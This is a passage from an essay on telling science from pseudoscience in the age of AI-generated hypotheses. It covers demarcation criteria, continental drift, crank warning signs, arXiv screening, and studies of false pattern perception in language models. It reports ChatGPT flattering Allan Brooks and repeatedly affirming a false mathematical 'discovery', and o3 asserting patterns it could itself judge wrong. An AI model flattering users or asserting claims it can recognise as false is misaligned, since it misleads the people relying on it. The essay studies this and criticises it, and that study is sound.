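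Monton tests Thagard's criterion with a story in which nine-tenths of the people working on a struggling theory are trying hard to improve it and the rest are not. A scientist then murders all the hard workers. By Thagard's definition the theory has now become pseudoscientific, although neither its content nor the evidence has changed. Monton finds this implausible. The story also shows why such a criterion is of little use in choosing experiments, since the murders would not affect the chance that an experiment on the theory succeeds.

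### What exactly is on trial?

Sven Ove Hansson, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on science and pseudoscience, compares three biochemists. The first makes an experimental error and wrongly concludes that a protein is essential to muscle contraction. The second does sloppy experiments in many areas, including muscle contraction. The third keeps doing sloppy experiments and always takes them to show that the protein has a role that other scientists do not accept. Hansson thinks most people would call only the third biochemist's work pseudoscience, because it involves a sustained effort to promote a deviant doctrine. Someone who saw only one result from each biochemist could not tell whose result was whose.

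Hansson calls a claim pseudoscientific if it conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available on its subject and belongs to a doctrine whose main proponents try to pass it off as the most reliable knowledge. If a researcher labels an AI hypothesis as untested, it cannot be pseudoscience on this definition, even if its grounds are imaginary. The same hypothesis might count as pseudoscience if a company built a doctrine around it and presented it as established fact. Boudry (2019) builds on Hansson's work in *Diagnosing pseudoscience in real life (a tribute to Sven Ove Hansson)* and recommends looking for symptoms of pseudoscience, which overlap with the older lists of crank signs.

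In *The Demarcation Problem*, Pigliucci treats science as a cluster concept, like "game". Games share many features, but no single feature belongs to all games and nothing else. He places fields and ideas on two scales, one for empirical support and one for theoretical soundness. Astrology scores very low on both. Superstring physics has sophisticated mathematics but almost no connection to new evidence, so it scores high only on theory. An untested hypothesis has little direct empirical support, so its position depends mostly on theory. Before testing, the successful and unsuccessful liver proposals would have scored nearly the same.

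Bárdos and Tuboly (2025) write in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem* that many attempts to separate science from pseudoscience have focused on the end products of science and neglected the process. They recommend paying more attention to attitudes. That is probably the right direction for understanding pseudoscience, but it makes the criteria harder to apply to a hypothesis that comes with no record of anyone's attitude.

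Laudan thought that the 
search for criteria separating science from pseudoscience confused what makes a belief scientific with what makes it well founded or fertile. Science includes both well-tested theories and wild speculation. Laudan wanted philosophers to drop the word "pseudoscience" and ask only about the evidence for each claim. Pigliucci replies that a boundary can be useful without being sharp, and that Laudan demanded too much by asking for conditions that every science meets and nothing else does.

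Pigliucci's position is stronger when the decision is about a whole doctrine, as when a school board considers creationism, but Laudan's advice is better for a single hypothesis. Monton imagines Alice, who says she has achieved cold fusion, and Bob, who accuses her of pseudoscience. It would be more useful for them to argue about whether her evidence supports her claim than about what "pseudoscience" means.

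That argument usually needs someone who knows the subject. Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, argues that the word "demarcation" hides this because it suggests a border marked on the ground, where anyone can see which country a tree stands in. Applying a definition can be harder. Most people know what a bacterial disease is, but even a specialist may struggle to decide whether a particular patient has one. Hansson therefore leaves the definition of pseudoscience to philosophers and the diagnosis of particular claims to experts in the field.

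### What could stand in for conduct?

Researchers can apply Lakatos's measure to an AI system's successive hypotheses if someone keeps a record of the revisions. In the Co-Scientist tests, for example, the compound KIRA6 worked at a far lower dose on one leukaemia cell line than on another. Suppose the system then proposes that KIRA6 works on some leukaemias and not on others. This revision fits the results but predicts nothing new. Suppose instead that the system proposes that the compound works on cells that depend heavily on the enzyme it blocks. Researchers could measure that dependence in a third cell line and predict the response before testing it. The second revision is theoretically progressive, and it would become empirically progressive if the prediction succeeded.

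Many revisions in such a log will have happened before any experiment, in response to criticism from another copy of the model. These revisions show whether the system can answer objections, not whether it can learn from a failed prediction. A confirmed prediction may also be less impressive than it looks, because the result may have been in the model's training data. And some systems don't produce a series of theories in Lakatos's sense. If a program drops each failed hypothesis and generates an unrelated one, no theory builds on the one before, and Lakatos did not count such simple trial and error as science.

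A new hypothesis can also be judged by the record of the programme it belongs to. The liver proposals drew on epigenetics, a field with many successful predictions, which is a reason to prefer them to a proposal based on homeopathy. But a field's record does not help in choosing between two proposals from that field, which is the more common problem for a specialised laboratory.

Guan and colleagues tested the DNMT1 idea and published its failure alongside the success of vorinostat, which is a reason to trust their report of both. But good conduct by the people who take up a hypothesis does not make it more likely to be true. A careful researcher can rigorously test astrology, and in another of Monton's examples, a man called Fred believes general relativity because fairies have assured him that it is true. Careful users do limit the damage from a bad idea, because they will notice when it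 fails.

### Continental drift in the 1920s

Continental drift is a good test of these criteria because many scientists rejected it, yet its central claim turned out to be right. In 1912 the German meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had once formed a single landmass and had since moved apart. Cottier's *Continental Drift* recounts that people once regarded the idea as pseudoscience and ridiculed Wegener for it. According to Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, only a few scientists around 1960 thought drift worth their attention even as a working hypothesis.

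Wegener had a good deal of evidence for continental drift. The coastlines of Africa and South America fit together, and similar rocks and fossils of the same land animals occur on both sides of the Atlantic. Ancient ice sheets had left traces in places that are now hot. Many geologists explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk, but Wegener objected that continental rock is too light to sink into the denser rock of the sea floor. Unlike the land bridges, drift also implied that the continents might still be moving, which surveyors could check. Drift therefore did well by Rothbart's standard.

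Wegener's hypothesis lacked a force strong enough to move a continent. He suggested tidal forces and a weak force that pushes continents towards the equator, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that such forces were far too small. Wegener also got the speed wrong. He thought Greenland was moving away from Europe by metres or even tens of metres a year. Longitude measurements in the 1920s seemed to confirm this, but they were mistaken, and the true figure is about two centimetres a year.

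Drift was clearly falsifiable, but falsifiability alone would have been a dangerous guide. With accurate instruments, surveyors in 1925 would have refuted Wegener's figure for Greenland, and anyone who abandoned theories at the first refutation would have abandoned drift. Drift does better by Lakatos's measure, because it made novel predictions and Lakatos wanted people to treat young programmes leniently. He thought they may need decades to succeed, and drift needed about five. In the 1960s surveys showed that the magnetic stripes in the sea floor on either side of a mid-ocean ridge mirror each other, as they should if new floor forms at the ridge and spreads both ways. By then the theory had changed a great deal. In plate tectonics the sea floor moves too, whereas Wegener had continents pushing through it. The longitude measurements show that Lakatos's measure can also mislead, since for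 a few years a novel prediction appeared to have succeeded when it had not.

Thagard's criterion would also not have classed drift as pseudoscience, because drift's supporters worked on its main problem. The geologist Arthur Holmes, for example, suggested that slow currents of hot rock inside the Earth could carry the continents. On Pigliucci's scales, drift would have had fair empirical support and weak theory, which would have placed it far from astrology. Hansson's definition gives a less certain answer, because it depends on whether drift conflicted with the best knowledge of the time. Jeffreys's calculation did not establish such a conflict, because it ruled out only the forces that Wegener had proposed, but recognizing this required knowledge of geophysics.

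Most of the criteria would have supported continued work on continental drift, but they would also have supported work on some hypotheses that failed. From the 1930s, a few geologists explained the matching coastlines by supposing that the Earth had expanded, splitting a continental crust that once covered the whole globe. Their idea was wrong, even though it was falsifiable, had novel consequences and attracted hard-working supporters for decades. Distinguishing it from drift took evidence that nobody had in 1930. Even that evidence may not have ended the debate by itself. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, questions the usual story that new facts simply overcame prejudice, and stresses that experts also had to reach agreement.

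### Is falsifiability at least a minimum requirement?

Some valuable ideas ruled nothing out at first. This is a difficulty for a defender of Popper who concedes the points above but still insists that such hypotheses are not worth a laboratory's time. Ancient Greek atomism made no prediction that anyone could check, and physicists won over most of the remaining sceptics only in the early twentieth century, by studying how tiny particles jitter in water. Popper himself wrote in 1976 that Darwinism was "not a testable scientific theory", and took back his criticism of natural selection the following year. He also accepted that untestable ideas often become testable later. He thought much of what Freud and Adler wrote was important and might one day belong to a testable psychology.

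These examples count against using falsifiability to decide which ideas deserve any thought at all. They give less reason to spend money on an experiment now, because an experiment can't test an idea if no result would count against it. Before booking equipment, a laboratory can reasonably require a proposal to name a result that would refute the idea, and send vague proposals back for more work. For an AI-generated idea, this usually means asking the system to be more specific, which takes very little work.

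For the same reason, passing the requirement is weak evidence in an idea's favour. Suppose that ten proposals in a hundred are true, and that a language model can name a refuting result for nine in ten of the true proposals and nine in ten of the false ones. The ninety proposals that pass would be easier to test than the rest, but only nine of them would be true, which is still one in ten.

The requirement is more useful in Popper's stricter form, in which a success counts only if people who did not know the theory would have expected a different result. A reviewer can check this before the experiment by describing the set-up to a specialist, without mentioning the hypothesis, and asking what will happen. If the specialist expects the same result as the AI system, that result would give little reason to believe the hypothesis.

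## Do the warning signs of crank work still work when an AI writes the text?

Crank work is theorizing by people who are very confident, out of touch with what a field knows, and unmoved by correction. Philosophers haven't agreed on how to separate science from pseudoscience, but several scientists who receive many such theories have published lists of warning signs so that a busy reader can put a manuscript aside within minutes. They compiled these lists when the person with the theory usually had to write the paper too, but a language model can now write it.

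### Four lists

One of the earliest lists comes from a talk that a Nobel Prize-winning chemist gave in 1953. Irving Langmuir (1968), in *Pathological Science*, described honest and competent scientists who had fooled themselves. Two physicists at Columbia University, for example, thought that alpha particles captured electrons only at certain exact voltages. One of them, Barnes, counted faint flashes on a screen in a dark room, and believed that a change of a hundredth of a volt made the effect vanish. Langmuir secretly had an assistant change the voltage by much more, and Barnes's counts turned out to have nothing to do with it. Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube. Langmuir listed six symptoms of such cases:

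1. A barely detectable cause produces the largest effect, and strengthening the cause makes little difference.
2. The effect stays close to the limit of detection, or takes very many measurements to show up.
3. The researchers claim great accuracy.
4. They propose fantastic theories that go against experience.
5. They meet criticism with excuses invented on the spot.
6. The proportion of supporters to critics rises to about half, then falls gradually to nothing.

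Martin Gardner, a popular writer on mathematics and science, described cranks themselves rather than their results. *Gardner on Pseudo-scientists* (2010) reprints part of his *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, first published in 1952 and reissued under this title in 1957. Gardner's typical crank works in isolation from journals and scientific societies. He thinks he is a genius, regards his colleagues as blockheads and believes they are persecuting him. He attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, often in jargon he invented. Gardner thought most cranks knew too little to write a paper with "even a surface resemblance to a significant study". A few were well educated, and he called their books "highly deceptive imitations of the genuine article" (quoted in Leiter, *On “Cranks”*, 2010).

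*The Crackpot Index*, written by the mathematical physicist John Baez in 1998, scores theories on such signs. Baez had learned to spot them while moderating an internet discussion group on physics. A theory starts with −5 points and gains one for every statement that is widely agreed to be false, three for every logical inconsistency, and five for each word in capitals or each misspelling of Einstein as "Einstien". An undefined new term adds 10 points, naming something after yourself adds 20, and comparing yourself to Galileo adds 40. The highest penalty, 50 points, is for claiming that a theory is revolutionary but giving no concrete testable predictions.

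Scott Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, asked in 2008 how a reader could decide in ten minutes whether a claimed solution to a famous problem was worth reading. Aaronson, a computer scientist, gave these signs:

1. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting program in mathematics.
2. They don't understand the question.
3. Their approach seems to prove something much stronger, and perhaps false, which they never discuss.
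4. It conflicts with a known impossibility result that they never mention.
5. They retreat to weaker claims by the end.
6. They go straight into technicalities without a new idea.
7. They don't build on earlier work.
8. They spend a lot of space on standard material.
9. They dwell on practical consequences or philosophical implications.
10. Their techniques seem too weak for the problem.

Aaronson soon added that wrong papers often don't discuss the barriers that stopped earlier attempts or explain how the new approach gets past them.

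The items fall into four groups, and a language model affects each group differently.

| Kind of sign | Examples from the lists | Effect of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Style | No TeX, misspelt names, words in capitals | Removes nearly all of them |
| Ignorance of the field | No use of earlier work, misunderstanding the question, silence about barriers | Hides them from a quick reader |
| Attitude | Comparisons with Galileo, complaints of persecution, instant excuses | Removes them from the text, though they may still appear in conduct |
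| Content | Effects at the limit of detection, conflict with known results, no testable prediction | Mostly leaves them in place, except that it can easily add a prediction |

### Costly signals

Style used to be informative because good style was hard to acquire. Economists call this kind of evidence a costly signal. In Michael Spence's standard example, from 1973, an employer can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find a degree easier to earn. If anyone could get one with almost no effort, it would stop being evidence.

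For *Automating the Horae* (2016), Reyes-Galindo interviewed Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review. Ginsparg said that people who train in a field and read its papers learn to write in a very specific language that outsiders don't reproduce. Fluent jargon, the right format and apt references therefore suggested that an author had spent years in the field. Trained people are more likely to avoid elementary mistakes, but these signs were never evidence for the claim itself.

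In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 manuscripts are sound, and 45 of those look professional, as do 19 of the 950 unsound ones. A reader who opens only the professional-looking manuscripts will find that 70% are sound. If language models then raise the number of unsound manuscripts that look professional from 19 to 760, that figure drops to less than 6%, barely better than the 5% expected from picking at random. A clumsy manuscript also becomes weaker evidence of a bad idea, because the share of clumsy manuscripts that are sound rises from about one in 190 to one in 39.

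A model can write fluently about physics even when it draws only on fringe work. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes a model whose answers about gravitational waves drew on ten papers from viXra, an alternative to arXiv that accepts papers arXiv would not. The model said that the waves are real but are oscillations of the gravitational field or the quantum vacuum, not ripples in spacetime. Experts scored this answer 1 and 0 out of ten, and scored ordinary ChatGPT's answer to the same question 7 and 9. The researchers warned that such models could mislead people "precisely because of their professional fluency". The researchers chose the ten papers themselves, so the experiment shows that a model can make fringe physics sound professional, but not how often this happens.

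### Which signs survive?

Aaronson estimated that checking whether a paper was written in TeX was enough to catch at least 60% of wrong mathematical breakthroughs. That test is now almost useless, as are checks of spelling and capital letters, because a language model can get all three right on request. Undefined terms are still a partly useful warning sign. A model can define one invented term using another, but a patient reader can follow the definitions to see whether they ever reach something that people can measure or calculate.

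Careless use of AI also leaves new signs. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a year's suspension from arXiv for submitting unchecked model output, such as citations to papers that don't exist or leftover instructions to fill in the real numbers. Such mistakes show that nobody checked the text, so they are a good reason to distrust the rest of it. But an author can remove them in a few minutes, so their absence is weak evidence of care.

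Signs of ignorance are still useful if the reader looks beyond the reference list. Aaronson's complaint was that wrong papers don't *build on* earlier work, and a model can cite a theorem without using it. To check whether the argument uses an important citation, the reader can ask which step would fail without it. The discussion of barriers needs a similar check, since a model can easily write a paragraph about why earlier attempts failed. The reader has to find the step where they failed and see what the new argument does there. This check can also reject good ideas. Continental drift would have failed it because it lacked a strong enough force to move the continents.

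The warning signs found by checking an argument against known facts are the most reliable when an AI writes the text, because they don't depend on who wrote the argument. Aaronson gives the example of 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions, each involving three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. In 2SAT, each condition involves only two variables, and computers can solve the problem quickly. If a proof that 3SAT is hard would work just as well for 2SAT, the proof must be wrong, and a reader can tell this without finding the mistake. Known impossibility results also let a reader reject an argument quickly. Aaronson rejected some papers unread because they broke a limit he had proved.

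It is harder to judge whether a paper lacks a new idea or uses techniques that seem too weak. A celebrated proof showed that computers can quickly tell whether a number is prime. One commenter on Aaronson's list thought the proof broke the rules about new ideas, earlier work and weak techniques, but Aaronson saw a big new idea in it and a reason why nobody had tried it before. These signs also depend on the assumption that if standard methods could solve a famous problem, somebody would already have used them to do it. That assumption becomes less safe when AI systems can try far more combinations of standard methods than people have.

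Langmuir's symptoms remain useful because better writing cannot make a weak effect stronger. Some French physicists believed that bricks left in the sun gave off "N-rays", yet ten bricks had no more effect than one. Before any experiment, it is worth asking whether an AI-generated hypothesis predicts that a larger dose will produce a larger effect, and over what range. An effect near the limit of detection can still be real. The first gravitational waves that physicists detected, in 2015, changed the length of a four-kilometre detector by less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. But the result did not depend on anyone's eyesight, and two detectors far apart recorded matching signals.

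When an AI writes the text, comparisons with Galileo and complaints of persecution disappear unless the user asks for them. Langmuir's fifth symptom, meeting criticism with instant excuses, is about conduct, but a model makes that harder to interpret too. Gardner described brilliant cranks who had anticipated every objection and answered it ingeniously. Now anyone can paste a referee's objection into a chatbot and send back a polished reply within a minute. A reply is more convincing if it leads to a new prediction, as Lakatos required, or if the author concedes something.

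The surviving signs mostly help to find bad proposals and are much less useful for identifying good ones. In the liver study, both the successful epigenetic proposal and the unsuccessful one would have passed a check for these signs.

### How a chatbot's agreement can create a false discovery

Chatbots can also lead people into false discoveries that they probably wouldn't have made alone. In August 2025, Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported in The New York Times on Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter near Toronto. Brooks asked ChatGPT to explain pi, then offered his own thoughts about mathematics and physics, which it praised as insightful. Over three weeks and about 300 hours of conversation, these grew into a supposed new theory of numbers called "chronoarithmics". ChatGPT told him the theory could break the encryption that protects the internet, and he tried to warn security experts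 and government agencies.

Unlike Gardner's crank, Brooks kept looking for correction. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and every answer reassured him. He finally described the theory to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, and its answer put the theory's chance of being real at close to zero. Brooks then gave up the theory.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user. It arises partly because developers train models to give answers that people rate highly. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes preferred a convincingly written answer that matched their views to a correct one. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, later examined 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. More than 85% of them showed unwavering agreement, and more than 90% affirmed that Brooks was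 special.

A long conversation makes this worse, because a language model continues the text it is given. Once ChatGPT had called the theory a breakthrough, that praise became part of the text it was continuing. Hill and Freedman gave parts of the conversation to two other chatbots, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and both continued much as ChatGPT had, even though Gemini was sceptical when given the idea in a new conversation.

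A model's agreement is evidence for an idea only if the model would have disagreed with a bad one. If it agrees with almost any idea, 50 reassurances are hardly better evidence than one, and one is very weak evidence. The case also shows why a reader can't judge a claim by the user's attitude. A user may be modest, open to correction and sincere, and still send out an imagined discovery in a model's confident prose.

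### arXiv's filters and the flood of papers

arXiv began using software to find unusual submissions long before chatbots. Reyes-Galindo describes a program that Ginsparg built to sort papers by subject, using technical words such as "superconductivity" and "black hole". Ginsparg was surprised to find that the papers it could not place were often fringe work. Another filter ignored technical words and counted the commonest words in the language, like "the" and "of". The pattern of these words differs between physics and computer science, and some fringe papers matched neither. Ginsparg called the result "The Holy Grail of Crackpot Filtering".

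The software only flagged papers, and volunteer moderators decided what to do with them. They could publish a paper, reject it, move it to another subject or put it in "general physics", which unofficially served as a quarantine for papers that no specialist community wanted. In the year to June 2015, they rejected just under 1% of physics submissions.

Both filters measure how closely a paper resembles existing papers, and language models learn to write by imitating existing text. The filters therefore probably work less well on a paper written by a model, even if its content is just as odd. Moderators have a similar problem because, according to *Preprint Déjà Vu* (2017), they usually judge from the title and abstract alone.

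Moderators also have far more to read. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, so the monthly number roughly doubled in eight years and then again in two. The September 2026 papers also generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Some of this growth is legitimate research that AI has sped up. But Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (quoted in Gault, 2026).

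On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at once. Boboris says there used to be a practical limit on how fast anybody could produce papers, and calls the new rule a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools. The rule in effect makes submissions scarce again, so authors with many papers have to choose which to submit. If they know which are best, readers benefit.

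However, the limit also burdens careful authors. Avasthi (2026) gives the example of a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work, and objects that rejected papers count towards the limit too. The rule may also be easy to avoid. It applies only to the person who submits, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting, and Avasthi points out that a paper mill could do the same.

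Avasthi would rather fast-track papers that come with raw data, code and version histories. This fits Spence's theory better, because honest researchers produce such records anyway, while faking them convincingly takes work. But faking them may get easier as AI improves. And although records can show that somebody did an experiment, an untested hypothesis has few records.

### The competent outsider

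Stricter screening risks shutting out people who have good ideas but don't write or work like insiders. Aaronson worried about becoming known for failing to recognise a new Ramanujan. Ramanujan was a largely self-taught Indian mathematician whose letters to English mathematicians contained remarkable results. Gardner admitted that scientists had sometimes rejected good ideas, but argued, in a passage that EPFL quotes, that "a certain degree of dogma" was "both necessary and desirable" because otherwise scientists would have to examine every new notion that came along. AI strengthens that argument because there are now many more notions to examine.

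Reyes-Galindo describes a physicist, given the pseudonym Sisyphus, who spent about 35 years applying unusual mathematics to theoretical physics. Sisyphus had published in arXiv's main category for high-energy theory, but then submitted a paper whose style he admitted was glib and unprofessional. A referee rejected a longer version without the glibness, saying that Sisyphus had been writing such papers for decades. He eventually published it in a conference volume, and arXiv put it in general physics. The case is evidence that screening can exclude a competent person, but not that it lost a discovery, because nobody has shown that his idea was right. In another case, arXiv kept a researcher's paper out of the high-energy theory category until a journal accepted it, which suggests more clearly that the screening was mistaken.

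A language model could help such authors by putting a sound argument into the style that specialists expect. But it can put anyone's argument into that style, so readers have more reason to look at who the author is. In January 2026 arXiv stopped accepting an academic email address as sufficient for new authors, and Gault reports that new authors now need an endorsement from an existing author. This is reasonable when text no longer shows whether its author knows the field, but it is hardest on people who know the field and have nobody in it to vouch for them.

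## How readily do language models see patterns that are not there?

When Allan Brooks talked to ChatGPT, he offered ideas and the chatbot agreed with them. A language model can also come up with false patterns of its own when someone asks it what some data show. This matters because many AI-generated hypotheses start from a pattern that a model reports in a dataset or a set of papers. Psychologists measure the same tendency in people, and researchers have recently adapted some of their methods for models.

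### False alarms in people

Whitson and Galinsky (2008), in *Lacking control increases illusory pattern perception*, reported six experiments on illusory pattern perception, which is much the same as apophenia. People who lacked control were more likely to see images in noise, find false correlations in stock market information, perceive conspiracies and develop superstitions. But *Experimental manipulations of personal control do not increase illusory pattern perception* describes seven experiments by other researchers that found no such effect. The tasks are still useful, whatever causes the errors.

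A more direct method is to count mistakes. Grant, Balser and colleagues (2014), in *A False-Positive Detection Bias as a Function of State and Trait Schizotypy*, showed 131 people 216 strings of 15 letters and asked whether they had seen a word in each. Some strings contained a word, and others contained a made-up word or only random letters. Answering "yes" when there was no word counted as a false alarm. *Apophenia as the disposition to false positives* counted false alarms on several tasks, in samples of 1,193 and 195 people. False alarms were still linked to openness to experience after the researchers allowed for intelligence.

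People can have a high false-alarm rate for two reasons. They may be bad at telling words from random letters, or they may be too ready to answer "yes". Signal detection theory separates these with two measures:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% about −1. Someone with a higher d′ is better at telling the two cases apart, and someone with a lower c needs less evidence before reporting a pattern.

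Suppose Anna has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 2 and a c of 0. Ben has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. His d′ is also about 2, but his c is about −1, so he would do as well as Anna if he were stricter. Carla also has 50% false alarms but only 84% hits, so her d′ is 1. If she were stricter, she would have fewer false alarms but miss more words than Anna.

Müller and Hartmann (2023), in *Linking paranormal and conspiracy beliefs to illusory pattern perception*, separately measured how well 723 people detected real patterns (sensitivity) and how readily they reported a pattern (criterion). People with stronger paranormal beliefs were worse at detecting real patterns and more ready to report one. The results for conspiracy beliefs were less clear, and other sources of variation mattered more than either kind of belief. Links with personality are also uncertain, since *No Correlation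 Between Perception of Meaning and Positive Schizotypy* found that unusual perceptions and beliefs were related to neither sensitivity nor criterion in a Japanese sample.

### Rules for random numbers

The closest equivalent for language models is a test with number series in *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025). The title comes from Francis Bacon, who wrote in 1620 that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues showed five models the first five numbers of each of 724 series. Some series followed a simple rule, such as adding the same number each time. Others followed a rule except for one number that was off by one, and 200 were random, although the numbers always increased in half of these. The researchers asked the models to explain the regularity in one sentence.

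An explanation counted as a success if it fitted all five numbers. For series without a clean rule, answering that the series was random also counted. OpenAI's o3 model scored the answers. In a trial, it agreed with the researchers on whether an explanation was acceptable in 20 of 21 cases.

All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly, but their average success rate on the 100 fully random series was 26.8%. When the researchers added a sentence telling the models they could answer "random" if they found no significant regularity, the average rose to 78.0%.

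| Model | Success on random series | Success when "random" was allowed | Answered "random" | Answered "random" when allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% | 5% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% | 28% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% | 14% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% | 17% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 26.8% | 78.0% | 12.8% | 75.8% |

The success rates understate how often the models reported a pattern in random numbers. For the series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 gave the rule that numbers in odd positions fall by 27 and those in even positions rise by 24. This counted as a success because the rule fits, but the only coincidence is that 86 − 59 equals 59 − 32, and anyone who tries enough rules will find one that fits by chance. If every answer other than "random" is a false alarm, the models' average false-alarm rate was 87% with the original prompt and 24%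 with the new one.

Many explanations did not fit the numbers. For 54, 74, 24, 5, 23, o3 proposed reversing the digits and then alternately adding and subtracting 29. That turns 54 into 74, but it turns 74 into 18, not 24. With the original prompt, o3 proposed a pattern for 72 of the 100 random series, but it rejected 48 of these explanations when it later scored them. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 sometimes asserts patterns that it can recognise as wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the scoring prompt also stated how each series had been generated, which may have made o3 stricter, although simple arithmetic was enough to reject the digit-reversal rule.

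The original prompt asked for "the regularity", which implies that there is one. Many people would probably also guess a rule if a teacher asked them this way, but Ishikawa and colleagues did not test people. The low success rates may therefore partly reflect the models' tendency to do what the user asks. This tendency is still a problem for research, because scientists often ask a model to explain a result without mentioning that it may be noise. Models also seem reluctant to propose null hypotheses.

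### Better judgement or a stricter criterion?

The extra sentence could have helped the models tell order from randomness, or it could only have made them more willing to answer "random". For o3, the false-alarm rate fell from 72% to 13%. It correctly explained 260 of the 262 fully ordered series with the original prompt and all 262 with the new one. This makes d′ hard to calculate, because z is infinite for a hit rate of 100%.

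If o3's true hit rate was 99.8% with both prompts, its d′ rose from 2.3 to 4.0, a large improvement. But if its d′ was 4.0 all along and only its criterion changed, its hit rate was 99.9998% with the original prompt and 99.8% with the new one. In both cases we would expect less than one miss in 262 series, so we can't tell from the ordered series which explanation is right.

The series with one number off by one are more informative because they are harder. For one type, the researchers took a series whose gaps grow by a fixed amount, such as 4, 7, 11, 16, 22, and changed one number by one. With the original prompt, no model called any of these series random. When the prompt allowed "random" as an answer, o4-mini gave it for 59% of them, and the share it explained correctly fell from 64% to 27%. Ishikawa and colleagues counted "random" as a success here, so o4-mini's official score rose from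 64% to 86%. But these series did have a rule, and a single error of the kind a real measurement might contain.

The extra sentence in the new prompt seems to have raised o4-mini's criterion for reporting a pattern without improving its ability to distinguish these altered series from the random ones. With the new prompt, it reported a pattern in 41% of the altered series and 7% of the random ones, a d′ of about 1.25. With the original prompt, it reported a pattern in 86% of the random series. At the same d′, it would be expected to report one in about 99% of the altered series, and it reported one in all of them.

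### Groups, companies and coincidences

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks adapted from earlier psychological experiments. About 100 people did each task, and each model did it 100 times.

In the community task, participants read statements about animals from two groups and chose which group a new teammate should come from. The larger group had 18 good actions and 8 bad ones, and the smaller group had 9 good and 4 bad, so the proportions were identical. The proportions were also identical in the investment task, where one company had 16 positive reports and 8 negative ones, another had 8 and 4, and participants chose which company's stock to buy. Mai and colleagues took it as a sign of an illusory pattern if participants chose the smaller option less than half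 the time.

In the conspiracy task, participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely it was that two events were connected, with 4 meaning "uncertain". In one story, the number of emails between your boss and a coworker jumps the day before you learn you won't be promoted. In the other, the families of three construction company owners stay at the same bed and breakfast, and all three companies later raise their prices.

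| | Chose the smaller group | Chose the smaller company | Average rating of connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 40% | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% | 6% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 21% | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 13% | 9% | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12% | 43% | 6.24 |
| Llama 8B | 17% | 48% | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 28% | 37% | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 11% | 66% | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32% | 30% | 4.58 |
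| Llama 4 Scout | 17% | 23% | 6.46 |
| Average of models | 15% | 31% | 5.37 |

On average, the models showed the effect more strongly than people did on all three tasks, though three models chose the smaller company more often than people did, and the DeepSeek model gave lower ratings of connection. Newer models were not steadily better than older ones. GPT-5.2, the newest model in the study, released in December 2025, gave the second-highest ratings of connection.

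Choosing the larger group can be rational, however. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance that the next action will be good as (good actions + 1) / (all actions + 2). It assumes that every possible rate of good behaviour is equally likely before any evidence is seen. The estimate is 19/28, or 67.9%, for the larger group and 10/15, or 66.7%, for the smaller one. Although the difference is tiny, someone who has to choose should take the larger group every time. The percentages in the table therefore don't show how strong a connection the models saw. Asking one model a hundred times is also more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people, so a slight preference can produce a very lopsided result.

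Mai and colleagues ran a control that weakens this defence. They gave the larger group a worse record, with 16 good actions and 8 bad ones, while the smaller group had 9 good and 4 bad. Under Laplace's rule, the smaller group then has the higher estimate, 66.7% against 65.4%. Yet GPT-4o chose the smaller group only 22% of the time, GPT-5.2 31%, Llama 28% and Qwen 35%. The results were similar for the companies, with counts of 14 and 8 for the larger and 8 and 4 for the smaller, except that Llama chose the smaller company 57% of the time.

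The defence still has some merit, because the differences are small. Someone who began with a firmer belief that animals behave well about half the time, as if they had already seen three good and three bad actions from each group, would still very slightly prefer the larger group. For the companies, the same preference would require starting with more than four imagined reports of each kind. It seems more likely that the number of positive statements influenced the models. When the groups were the same size but had different records, the models usually chose the better one, so they could use proportions when quantity did not interfere.

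This looks more like poor weighing of evidence than seeing a connection that isn't there, since nobody asked the models whether group membership was related to good behaviour. The conspiracy task is closer to apophenia, but its correct answer is debatable. Three competitors who meet and then all raise their prices may well have fixed them, so a rating of 5 or 6 does not seem absurd.

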